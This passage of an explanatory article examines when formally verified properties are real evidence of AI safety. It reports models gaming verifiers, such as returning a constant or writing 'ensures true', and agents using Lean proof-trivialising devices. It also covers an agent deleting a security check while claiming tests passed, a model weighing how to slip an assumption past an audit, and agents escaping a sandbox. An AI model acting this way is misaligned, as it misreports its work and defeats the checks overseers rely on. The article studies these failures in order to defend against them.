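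Misu and colleagues count a wrong output as rejected only if the verifier proves that the contract excludes it, and as accepted only if the verifier proves that the contract allows it. If neither proof succeeds, they leave the case out of the score. This rule is better, but a score could then rest on very few cases, so a developer should also report how many the verifier decided. Goldweber and colleagues give similar advice to people who test specifications by hand. When a proof about an example fails, they recommend trying to prove the opposite before spending time on hints for the solver.

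DafnyCert needs a successful proof for either verdict, and it confirms weakness by running both programs. It settled 91.3% of the methods automatically, and Silva and colleagues supplied evidence for the rest separately. The tool still relies on a failed proof in one step, the `assert false` test it uses to rule out a precondition that no input can meet. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this test can miss a contradiction. One input that meets the precondition would prove that it can be met.

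## Specifications written or exploited by AI systems

Language models now write much of the code, specifications and proofs that verifiers check, and some developers train models by rewarding them when a verifier accepts their output. Careless engineers occasionally write weak specifications, but this training pushes a model towards them whenever they are available.

### Why rewarding acceptance favours weak statements

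A weaker statement holds whenever a stronger one does, and sometimes when the stronger one doesn't. It is also usually easier to prove. Keeping only the statements a verifier accepts will therefore leave too many weak ones, even if nobody intends to cheat.

This can happen without any training. In *ATLAS*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which a language model writes contracts for Dafny programs and corrects them in response to error messages. They found that repeated corrections gradually weakened the postconditions.

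Reinforcement learning makes the effect stronger. A model produces several answers to one task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. It gives 0.05 for output that contains usable Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiles, and another 0.30 if it verifies. These rewards total 0.20 for a meaningful specification that compiles but fails verification, and 0.50 for `ensures true`, a postcondition that permits anything.

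Suppose a model makes eight attempts. Seven are meaningful but fail, and the eighth is `ensures true`. The training method subtracts the group's average score, 0.2375, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.1. The trivial attempt gets +2.6 and each meaningful one gets −0.4. After the update, the model is more likely to write `ensures true` and less likely to attempt anything harder.

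### The model that returned zero

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to complete Dafny programs by writing code for a supplied specification. A program received the full reward if it verified and part of it if it only compiled. On held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

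Tan then read the model's answers to five of these tasks at successive stages of training, and found that they had become short and repetitive. One task, Cowbell Packing, had a single postcondition, which required the result to be at least 0. The model's whole program was `result := 0`, which Dafny correctly accepted, since zero meets the specification. Another task was to compute the remaining area of a farm. Its specification included a function that calculated this area, and the model just called that function.

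| Pattern | Weakness in the training set-up | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial specification | The postcondition says too little about the task | Returned a constant or did nothing |
| Leaked solution | A function or predicate in the specification contains the answer | Called it instead of writing the algorithm |
| Reward for compiling | Code that compiles earns part of the reward without verifying | Settled on templates that compile |

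Tan does not report how common each pattern was, and five tasks are too few for an estimate. The later clean-up of the data gives a rough idea of the scale of the problem. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate every task for faithfulness to its description, leakage and difficulty, and kept only 196 of the 677 tasks from the original source. However, some of the other 71% may have been removed only because they were too easy.

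The same kind of training on a cleaned set, which also included tasks from other sources, ended with an average reward of 0.097, compared with 0.539 for the first run. Exploited specifications probably explain part of this gap, but the cleaned tasks were also harder. In another experiment, a larger model that could retry after seeing Dafny's error messages verified 31.1% of tasks within four attempts. Tan warns that too many things changed at once to attribute this result to the error messages.

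The trivial specification matters more for safety than the leaked solution, because it allows a valid proof for the program that always returns 0, which is wrong. A program that calls the leaked function defeats the purpose of the exercise but still returns the correct area.

### Exploiting a specification and writing one

Tan's model exploited specifications it had been given. A model can also write the weak specification itself, as with the contracts without postconditions that Misu and colleagues counted. Suppose a developer asks a model for a gateway that satisfies claim C, that a high-risk request is never allowed. The model can satisfy C with a gateway that blocks every request. That gateway is a bad program, and the developer has to repair the specification to prevent it.

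Now suppose the developer supplies a good gateway and asks the model to specify it. The model can write claim B, that every action is one of the four. The proof then contains no information about the gateway, even though the gateway is good, so the developer needs a way to measure the specification's strength. A model may also receive a sound specification and weaken it while writing the code. To detect that, the developer has to compare the final specification with the original.

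### Rewarding stronger specifications

Huang and colleagues added two safeguards to their scheme for models that write specifications. One gives a total score of zero to trivial annotations such as `ensures true` and `requires false`. In the group of eight attempts, this reverses the signs, so the trivial attempt gets −2.6 and the others get +0.4. Huang and colleagues did not test the rule on its own, so its contribution is unknown. If the rule missed a disguised trivial annotation, such as "the result is negative or at least 0", that annotation would still score 0.50.

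The other safeguard adds as much as 0.50 for completeness, the share of known wrong outputs that the specification rejects. To build the tests, the system runs the program on several inputs, records the outputs, and asks a language model for plausible wrong ones. For example, for a method that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty, the wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3 for the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] and 99 for the empty list.

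A weak contract for this method requires a non-empty list and guarantees a result no smaller than any element. It rejects the result 3 but accepts 14 and 100. It also accepts 99 for the empty list, because its precondition excludes that case. It therefore earns a quarter of the bonus. A second contract drops the precondition and also requires the result to be in the list, unless the list is empty. This contract earns three quarters of the bonus.

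In tests with a small model, removing the completeness reward cut the share of wrong outputs rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the verification reward instead raised that share to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning began. Every test in the suite is a wrong output, so the postcondition "false", which rejects everything, would get a perfect completeness score. The verifier prevents this by rejecting specifications that the program violates.

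For the largest model, with 7 billion weights, the full method raised the share of wrong outputs rejected from 18.2% to 24.3% on a benchmark it had not trained on. The share of programs that verified nearly doubled, to 10.4%. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger contracts can help programs verify, because Dafny checks each method against the contracts of the methods it calls, and a weak contract in one place can make a proof fail elsewhere. Acceptance therefore somewhat favours strong contracts when other verified code relies on them. Safety claims are usually contracts at the edge of a system, where nothing else in the proof uses them, so acceptance does not favour strong ones there.

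A reward based on a reference specification can stop rewarding improvements too early. In one example, a method searches a list for a name, and the reference constrains the result only when the method reports a match. A model trained to match or exceed the reference added a rule about the first item in the list and received full marks, although its specification rejected only 5 of 8 wrong outputs. The SpecRL model's specification covered every position in the list and rejected all 8.

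SpecRL runs the code and treats its outputs as correct, so if the code is faulty, it would reward the kind of "misled" specification that Wang and colleagues found. The method also requires deterministic programs and executable specifications.

### Freezing the specification before writing the code

ATLAS has a language model write the contract first and then freezes it. The model repeats the contract when it writes the code, and a check requires exactly the same preconditions and at least the same postconditions. This stops the model from avoiding a hard proof by writing a weaker contract. However, as Bakšys and colleagues describe it, the check compares the contract's clauses. If a clause uses a predicate defined by its own code, changing that code might change what the contract requires without changing the clause.

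Freezing a weak contract leaves it weak, so ATLAS first tests the contract on correct and altered outputs, much as Misu and colleagues do.

Bakšys and colleagues measured the value of these tests indirectly, by training a small model on the finished programs. The model solved 65.8% of one benchmark's tasks within five attempts, compared with 58.4% when they built the training data without the tests. On a benchmark that supplies the specifications, the tests made almost no difference. Nobody measured the effect of freezing by itself. ATLAS produced 2,751 verified programs from about 12,800 programming problems, and problems with undemanding contracts were presumably more likely to get through.

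Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, apply the same principle to reinforcement learning. Their models receive a fixed specification and write the code and proof over as many as 20 turns. An integrity audit extracts the specification from each submission and compares it with the original. It also searches for constructs that tell the verifier to accept something without proof. The audit overrules the verifier, which produces this order:

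| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with nothing altered or assumed | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified after a change to the specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Contains a forbidden assumption | −2 or less |

An incomplete proof earns credit for the share of required facts it establishes. The environment fixes the list of required facts before the model starts, so adding easy ones doesn't raise the score. A meaningful partial proof now scores higher than a complete proof of a weakened specification, which reverses the incentive that produced `ensures true`.

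Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the size of the model. By the end of training, the largest model's failure rate was close to zero, and its success rate at writing verified code for held-out Dafny tasks had risen from 66.1% to 93.5%. It reached only 71.0% when trained with a reward of 1 or 0, but that scheme also gave unsound proofs no reward, so the comparison measures the value of partial credit. Ma and colleagues did not train a model without the audit.

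The audit protects the specification from the model but does not test whether the specification is any good. In one training episode, the contract was impossible to satisfy. The model identified this and inserted an unchecked assumption, and the verifier reported that everything was proved. The audit imposed the penalty, and in its next turn the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the check. The audit searches for forbidden constructs using a list, so it would not penalize a construct missing from that list.

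In another experiment, agents had to repair real Python projects and also write and verify a small model of the behaviour that each repair required. In the last evaluation, 87.2% of the models verified, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's own tests. At least one attempt in seven therefore produced a verified model and a repair that failed the tests.

### Devices that make a proof trivial

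An agent can make a specification meaningless without editing it. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 software repositories in Lean, with 2,705 specifications, in which agents write both code and proofs. The grader copies only the permitted regions of an agent's work into a fresh repository, which undoes any edits to the specifications. It also rejects proofs that use axioms outside an approved list. A set of rules and a language model then check for subtler exploits.

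One such device exploits the difference between the definitions Lean checks and the code the computer runs. An agent can define a function as "some value that meets the specification", because Lean can choose an element without computing it. Once the agent proves that such a value exists, the function meets its specification by definition. The attribute `implemented_by` then makes Lean run different code, which no proof covers. Another device is to redefine a comparison for a particular type, for instance so that any two values count as equal.

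The strongest agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications when it wrote both code and proofs. The grader rejected 14% of its failures as cheating, or about 2% of all specifications. So even a capable agent used these devices, mostly where the proofs were hardest. Ye and colleagues do not report how many devices the screening missed, and the language model that helps with the screening can make mistakes.

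Vero also gives agents an honest way to respond to an impossible task. They can submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other, and Ye and colleagues then correct the fault. The model in Ma and colleagues' episode had no such option. But these proofs reveal only specifications that demand too much. A postcondition like "the result is at least 0" is easy to satisfy, so no such proof exists for it, and Ye and colleagues rely on human review to find incomplete specifications.

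Exploiting the freedom a specification leaves is sometimes legitimate. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was correct but slower. It proved all 250 specifications involved, compared with 201 when it had to use the original code. The specifications had no speed requirement, so a developer who needed one would have to add it.

### Proving that a task is defective

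*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) tries to find faulty tasks before an agent starts work. The paper studies coding tasks whose description and tests contradict each other. Agents given such tasks often cheat. In one case, an agent deleted a defence against session hijacking that the description required it to preserve, and reported that all tests passed.

SpecGuard divides the work between three AI agents:

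1. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean program that represents the intended behaviour.
2. Another agent translates the tests into Lean without judging or repairing them.
3. A third agent connects the two, and Lean checks whether the intended behaviour fails any of the tests. If it does, the proof serves as a certificate of the conflict.

Hiding the tests from the first agent prevents a corrupted test from influencing the specification that should expose it.

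Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted the tests of 349 tasks from real software projects. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard certified a conflict in 51.1% of them and found conflicts in about 6% more by running the specification without a complete proof. It returned "inconclusive" for about a third and wrongly cleared 8.1%, whereas a panel of five judgements by the same model, without the formal steps, wrongly cleared 39.8%. SpecGuard raised false alarms on 6.0% of sound tasks, compared with the panel's 2.3%. A developer who withheld both the flagged and the inconclusive tasks would stop about 92% of the corrupted tasks but also withhold 24% of the sound ones.

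The certificate proves a conflict between two translations, and AI systems wrote both. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 60 certified cases by hand and judged 52 of the specifications faithful. In 51 tasks, the corrupted test concerned something the description never mentioned, so the correct answer was "inconclusive". SpecGuard still certified a conflict in 32% of runs on these tasks, so the first agent must have filled the gap with its own assumptions.

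SpecGuard finds requirements that no program can meet, so it would not have flagged Cowbell Packing. A correct program for that problem returns a number that is at least 0, which makes the description and the specification compatible. Tan's model exploited requirements that were so weak that almost any program meets them.

### Can a fixed reward stay adequate?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen language models, argues that no fixed reward remains effective as models improve. Every verifier measures a substitute for what people want. A weak model cannot find where the substitute differs from what people want, so it improves by doing what they want. A stronger model finds those differences, and further training teaches it to exploit them. The team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding the verifier as the model improves.

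The evidence comes from ordinary tests and AI judges, not formal proofs. Coding agents learned to look up existing solutions and tamper with tests. After researchers filtered out poor tasks and began monitoring how agents reached their answers, the share of tasks solved by such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

Formal verification is an interesting test of the argument because part of the reward does not weaken as models improve. A sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement, however capable the model is. The paper cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide every interesting question about what programs do, but a proof checker only has to follow the steps of a proof the model supplies. Comparing a submitted specification with the original is equally mechanical. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the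 reward never changed, and the rate of audit failures fell as the models improved.

That result is weaker than it looks because the audit counts only the tricks it can detect. A model that had learned to avoid detection would produce the same falling curve. The largest model also had only 35 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading systems.

The argument is convincing for the parts of a reward that depend on someone's foresight. Tan's model received more reward as it found the gaps in its specifications. Once the model had passed the reference specification in the name-search example, it could learn nothing more from it. Lists of forbidden constructs need new entries whenever someone invents another trick. So a developer can leave the proof checker alone for years, but has to keep re-examining the specification and the list of forbidden constructs.

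If a developer trained a model to reject a certain kind of wrong output, a high score on that kind of output may show only that the training worked. Huang and colleagues therefore included a measure that their reward did not use, the share of specifications provably at least as strong as a reference. That share rose from 2.9% to 5.9%, which suggests a real but small improvement. A developer who presents AI-written specifications as safety evidence should likewise report at least one check that was not used to train the model.

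## Judging whether a verified property is evidence of safe AI behaviour

A developer can prove a consistent, non-vacuous theorem from a strong specification and still learn little about whether an AI system is safe. How much the result should change a reader's opinion of the system depends on how many unsafe systems would have passed the same verification.

### Evidence as a comparison

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory has to forbid something. If a theory is compatible with every possible observation, no observation can count in its favour. Similarly, every possible system satisfies a tautological property, so verifying that property is not evidence that a particular system behaves safely.

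Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, adds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. She calls such a test severe. The claim "The AI never leaks data" rules out many behaviours, but a week of runs in which the AI never encountered sensitive data is not a severe test of it.

Bayes's theorem expresses the same idea in numbers. Let p be the probability that a system is safe before we learn that it has the property, s the share of safe systems that have the property, and u the share of unsafe ones. Afterwards the probability that the system is safe is

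p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × u).

The ratio s/u is called the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the probability doesn't change. These invented examples start from p = 0.5:

| Safe systems with the property | Unsafe systems with the property | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 20% | 5 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 0.99 |
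| 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Claim E is that every request is labelled low risk. That would be a defect, so a proof of it should make a reader more worried, and the claim probably belongs in the last row.

The formula also shows that a long list of proofs can provide no evidence of safety. Twenty tautological properties leave the probability that the system is safe at 0.5. Two properties that each exclude 80% of unsafe systems raise it to 0.96 if the exclusions are independent, because only 4% of unsafe systems have both properties. But if the second property follows from the first, as claim D follows from claim C, the probability stays at the 0.83 given by the first property alone.

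Nobody knows these shares for real AI systems, and Mayo's account doesn't use prior probabilities. The formula is most useful for identifying what could make the likelihood ratio close to 1.

### Six criteria

A verified property is good evidence of safety if it meets these criteria:

1. Some system with the same interface fails the property.
2. The property depends on the component that the developer is vouching for, so that changing this component could break it.
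3. The property's conditions arise in use.
4. A deliberately unsafe variant of the system fails the property.
5. A violation corresponds to a named harm.
6. The proof's assumptions hold in deployment.

If no system fails the property, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the other criteria don't matter. Such properties are also an exception in computability theory. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) treats a program's safety as a claim about every input and every number of steps, and proves that no algorithm can settle such claims for all programs. The proof has to exclude specifications that no program violates, because an algorithm could settle those by always answering "safe". A developer should therefore be able to describe a system that fails the property. For example, a gateway that allows every request fails claim C, that a high-risk request is never allowed.

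A developer can check the second criterion with the havoc test. That test showed that claim C depends on the gateway, so the claim is evidence about the gateway and not about the AI. Many misleading announcements probably combine a true theorem about one component with a headline about another.

A vacuity check can establish that a condition arises in the model, but a runtime check is informative only if the condition also arises in use. Suppose a faulty gateway would let through 10% of high-risk requests. If the scorer labels n requests high risk during the monitoring period, the probability that the faulty gateway commits no violation is 0.9<sup>n</sup>. That is 1 for no such requests, 0.35 for ten and 0.005 for fifty. This probability doesn't depend on the total number of requests, which developers often quote. Some conditions, such as an emergency stop, ought to be rare, so engineers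 should trigger them in tests.

Checking that an unsafe variant fails the property is a much more demanding test than checking that an arbitrary system fails it. Mutation scores measure something similar, but they depend heavily on who chooses the faults. Bhardwaj and colleagues found and repaired 47 defective gates in their own software, then tested them on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. The gates rejected all 209, which would normally suggest that they accept less than 1.8% of bad work, but the same faults had guided the repairs. On a new family of faults, the unchanged gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged work. The unsafe variants should therefore come from someone who hasn't seen the property, and they should be unsafe in a way that people fear. For the gateway, one variant is an AI that satisfies claims C and D while sending out a customer list in small pieces, each of which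 the scorer labels low risk.

To check that a violation corresponds to a harm, a reader can ask the developer to finish the sentence "If this property were false, then …". For claim D, that a high-risk send is never allowed, the ending might be "a customer's private data could leave the company". For claim A, that the score lies between 0 and 1, it might be "a later calculation might crash". Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, recommends starting with the harms, listing what people are worried about and asking why each thing would or wouldn't happen. This order reveals harms that no property on the developer's list addresses.

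The last criterion matters because a proof rules out violations only while its assumptions hold. If there is a 2% chance that some request bypasses the gateway this month, a proof about the gateway can show only that the chance of a violation this month is at most 2%. Adding other agents can also invalidate an assumption. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. For example, suppose one agent may read private files but not send messages, and another may send messages but not read files. Neither can leak a file alone, but they can do it together if the first can pass text to the second.

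A property that meets the fourth criterion also meets the first, as long as the variant has the same interface. It still makes sense to start with the first, because it takes only a minute to check and is enough to reject claims A and B.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney published a proof in 2026 that is a good test of these criteria because they explain its method and limits in detail. It concerns PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. A framework is the ordinary software through which an AI acts on the world. In PocketFlow, a developer represents an agent as a graph, called a flow, whose nodes are steps of the work. Each node produces an action, and the framework's central loop follows the matching arrow to the next node.

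Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside a given workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

Moon and Varshney deliberately havoc the AI, declaring it in Dafny as a method with return type `Action` and no body, so the proof must hold whatever `Action` it returns. The proof therefore neither contains nor needs information about any AI model, and would be equally valid for one that was trying to steal files. Moon and Varshney compare the approach to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when the control system fails.

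The proof compares two models of the framework. An abstract model describes what the framework should do, and a more detailed one describes how its loop works. It has three parts:

1. The abstract model obeys the policy at every step, for every sequence of actions the AI could choose.
2. Each step of the detailed model corresponds to a step of the abstract model with the same action.
3. Whenever the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the corresponding detailed step.

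Any run of the detailed model starts in a state that matches a starting state of the abstract model, and by the second part, each further step also has a match. The matching steps form an abstract run with the same actions. That run obeys the policy by the first part, so the original run obeys it by the third. If the AI proposes a forbidden action, both models take a step with no external effect, so the rules restrict what the framework does, not just what it writes in its log.

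### The information barrier and the three gates

Language models wrote the specification, the two models and the proof in a seven-phase pipeline. A language model with access to the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code already does. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney gave the step that writes the safety property a description of the interface and a template for properties, but not the implementation. A later step has access to the code but cannot change the property.

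They express the barrier as an equation:

MI(P; I | R, θ) = 0.

P is the property, I the implementation, R the interface description with the template, and θ the language model's weights. The equation means that once we know R and θ, the implementation gives no further information about the property. This is true whenever R and θ determine P, so it would be true even if the language model had memorised all of PocketFlow, which is public code. The barrier usefully keeps the code out of the prompt, but the equation does not rule out the model having learned the code in training.

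Nor does the barrier rule out every tautology. Claim B, that every action is one of the four, is a tautology that anyone could write from the interface alone. Moon and Varshney therefore add three gates, which every specification must pass before the final proof:

| Gate | What it does | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Checks the syntax and types of the Dafny code, with a limit of 30 seconds | No errors |
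| Vacuity | Strips the main invariant to a basic condition and empties the supporting proofs | Verification fails |
| Discrimination | Inserts a plausible modelling error written by a language model | Verification fails |

The vacuity and discrimination gates change only the file that contains the proof, not the main theorem or the safety policy. They can therefore detect a proof that would pass regardless of its contents, but they can't detect a rule that never applies.

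### Two flows and an empty list

Moon and Varshney tried the pipeline on two flows, each with and without the barrier. The first is an agent that reads files, which the template fits well. Removing the barrier made little difference. The specification picked up a few traces of the code, such as comments citing particular lines, but did not become tautological. This flow therefore provides no evidence that the barrier prevents tautologies, though one example could hardly settle the question.

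The second flow is an agent that looks up documents before it answers. The real code checks that each document the agent reads is in `allowed_docs`, then adds it to the list `docs_read`. The template has neither field. Its closest matches are `tool_calls`, which lists the tools the agent has used, and `allowed_tools`, which lists the approved ones.

With the barrier in place, the language model treated reading a document as a kind of tool call. The specification required each such "call" to be on the approved list, so it had the right content, but a reader would have to unfold the definitions to discover that "tool" meant "document".

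Without the barrier, the language model could distinguish documents from tools. It left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step, so the list was always empty. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" held because there were no tool calls, and no rule covered the documents. Dafny accepted the proof, and all three gates passed.

Moon and Varshney report this failure and conclude that the gates are necessary but not sufficient. They propose an additional check that the list each rule governs can be non-empty. The standard vacuity check from model checking would also work. If we replace "is on the approved list" with "false", the rule becomes "there are no tool calls". Dafny should be able to prove that too, so one extra run per rule would have been enough to reveal the failure.

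### Auditing the result

The table applies the six criteria to the file-path rule in the first flow and to the tool rule in the second flow as specified without the barrier. In both cases, the developer vouches for the framework.

| Criterion | File-reading agent | Document agent, no barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Some system fails | Yes, a framework that reads any path | Yes, a framework that calls any tool |
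| It depends on the component vouched for | Yes | Not on the part that checks documents |
| Its conditions arise | Yes, the agent reads files | No, the list is always empty |
| An unsafe variant fails | Yes, if the variant omits the path check | No, an agent that reads forbidden documents passes |
| A violation is a named harm | Yes, reading private files | Not one that this agent could cause |
| The assumptions hold | Only if every effect passes through the framework | The same |

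The rule about file paths does well, but its formal version may have a gap. It requires each path to satisfy `StartsWith(path, workspace_root)`. If `StartsWith` is an ordinary text comparison, the path `/work/../private/keys` satisfies the rule for a workspace called `/work`, even though `..` means "go up one folder" on most computers and the path therefore leads outside the workspace. This is not a problem if other code resolves such paths before the check. An auditor would want to see that code, and would use a path like this one to build the unsafe variant.

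Moon and Varshney call the assumption in the last row effect exclusivity, meaning that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified loop. A Python function with direct network access would break this assumption, and a bug in the operating system might too, so they recommend also running the agent in a sandbox. The theorem is also about a model of the framework, not the running Python code. Dafny compiles the verified code to Python, and when tests mixed permitted and forbidden actions, they recorded only permitted ones.

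The result is not evidence that a particular AI is well behaved, because the AI's row in a havoc table would read "holds", meaning that the property holds whatever the AI does. Moon and Varshney don't claim that it is, and they exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from the method's scope because those depend on the meaning of what the AI writes.

### LeanGuard

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a program that checks each tool call an agent proposes against a policy written in Lean. The program allows a call only if some rule permits it, every requirement is met, no prohibition applies, and no error occurs during the check. They prove that its decisions always agree with an independent definition of the policy in temporal logic. Policies can refer to past events, for example by requiring that the customer confirm a refund before the agent issues it.

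On a customer-service benchmark, agents without a guard made calls that broke the policy and took effect in 2.0% of runs. The rate was 0.0% with LeanGuard, and 1.6% and 2.6% with two other guards. Sankar and colleagues state that the 0.0% "holds by construction", because LeanGuard determines which calls count as violations and blocks them all. A guard whose policy allowed everything would also score 0.0% against its own policy. The 2.0% rate without a guard is the informative number, since it shows that the forbidden situations do arise.

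Measures that LeanGuard does not define are better evidence. A language model judged the runs against the benchmark's original written policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without a guard and 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard and its feedback to the agent. The judge was sometimes wrong, and it was one of the five models under test. But some of the flagged runs exposed real gaps, including requirements that nobody had formalised and a recorded approval that left out the customer's payment limit.

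In a separate set of tests, attackers gave the agents malicious instructions. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also reduced the agents' success rate on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because in these tests it let them read data but not change it. In travel, finance and legal work, the success rates of direct attacks and harmless tasks both fell to zero, as they would with an agent that did nothing. LeanGuard did much better in telecom, because few harmless tasks there required changing data. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%.

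The property does not cover harm done through the agent's words, such as a false statement about a bill or a manipulated diagnosis. All 289 attacks that still succeeded did this kind of harm, and LeanGuard did not allow a call that changed anything in any of them. Among customer-service and travel attacks that succeed or fail on the text of the reply, Sankar and colleagues found that 30.2% still succeeded under LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it.

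### The case for guarantees by construction

Both projects depend on excluding a kind of failure by design, which many engineers regard as the strongest assurance there is. Memory safety is the usual example. A C program can read or write past the end of a list, and attackers have exploited such mistakes for decades. In ordinary Rust code, a program that tries to do this stops instead, so engineers don't have to search each program for the flaw or rely on tests to find it.

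*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that, in the systems that run AI, a proof eliminates an entire class of vulnerabilities instead of repairing one instance as a patch does. Its examples include keeping an agent within approved systems and limiting the data that can leave them. It accepts that verification cannot eliminate all risks.

No number of failed attacks can establish a safety property, and a capable AI may find a sequence of actions that the testers didn't think of. In July 2026, for example, agents at OpenAI escaped from a sandbox that the company had tested and validated. As *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* recounts, the agents combined vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

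Whether memory safety meets the first of the six criteria depends on what we count as the interface. Every program in ordinary Rust is memory safe, so the property doesn't distinguish one such program from another. But it does exclude many dangerous programs if we consider everything the developer could have written, including programs in C.

The gateway works in the same way. If the developer deletes `send` from the list of actions, that change is a real safety measure, because the AI could send before and now cannot. The change also makes "the AI never sends anything" true by construction and trivial to prove from the new type, but the developer still needs evidence that the shorter list describes everything the AI can do on the actual machine. Claim B would be valuable too if it meant that the AI can affect the world only through those four actions. The type declaration can't establish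 that, but a well-tested sandbox might support it.

### The case against

Critics object that the properties people can prove rarely concern the harms they fear. The most ambitious proposal they have in mind is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. It combines a mathematical model of how an AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model.

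Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks that many papers over-claim. Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to analyse usefully, and that the proposal replaces one problem with another, that of showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds also mentions the bound in claim A, that token probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which is easy to state but irrelevant.

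The sharpest disagreement is about biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring proof that whatever DNA-making machines produce is safe. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of our own genetic material does. A narrower version requires only proof that the machine never makes certain known pathogens. This is far more practical, but it doesn't cover new pathogens.

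Choosing how much detail to model is difficult even for machines that people understand well. Suppose engineers want to prove that a cargo ship won't lose power as it approaches a bridge. A model of every atom in the generator would be too large to use. The proof is easy on a circuit diagram because power sources in circuit diagrams don't fail, but the theorem would then be true however badly the crew had maintained the generator. This is a physical example of antecedent failure, and no vacuity check on the diagram would reveal that it leaves out generator failure.

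Supporters reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models, and that most bridges stand for a very long time. If engineers wrote their design rules in Lean, an AI could submit each new design with a proof that it follows the rules, and anybody could check the proof without trusting the AI. They add that failure rates from ordinary testing mean little once an intelligent adversary chooses the conditions.

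The reply holds for checking whether a design follows the rules, but people wrote those rules for engineers who want the bridge to stand. An AI that wanted the bridge to fall could search for a design that follows every rule and collapses anyway. That design would pass the check despite being the unsafe variant in the fourth criterion.

Franco and Gershenson's main objection is that safety is undecidable. For an agent that can use a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can always predict whether it will run a program equivalent to some known dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but remains intractable in general. However, a developer doesn't need an algorithm that works for every agent. Moon and Varshney prove that the framework blocks forbidden actions whatever the AI chooses, so they don't need to predict what it will do. The objection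 applies again when one of the permitted actions is "run any command". Moon and Varshney accept that their guarantee is then no stronger than whatever restricts the commands.

Some of the early scepticism was about the work that proofs require. AI agents have largely overcome that obstacle for software, as the 6.5 million lines of proof for libsignal show. They have helped less with modelling the world, and a proof about compiled code doesn't show what a language model will advise a patient to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, but it considered verification worth pursuing, including for AI-written code and for the software that contains an AI.

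The two sides come closest to agreeing on that kind of target. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. Supporters often propose modest guarantees, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a chip that stops working outside a permitted region. These properties can meet the criteria because it is easy to describe a system that fails them and a harm that would follow, and because the assumptions are about hardware and software that engineers can inspect.

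Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the main funders, has moved in a similar direction. Its Safeguarded AI programme began with a focus on controlling physical systems. In November 2025, the agency explained that it had abandoned the selection process for one part of the programme and widened another to include software, hardware and groups of AI agents (ARIA, 2025). It now plans to build open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work. If it succeeds, verified properties will become plentiful, and people will need to spend more effort deciding which ones are worth having.
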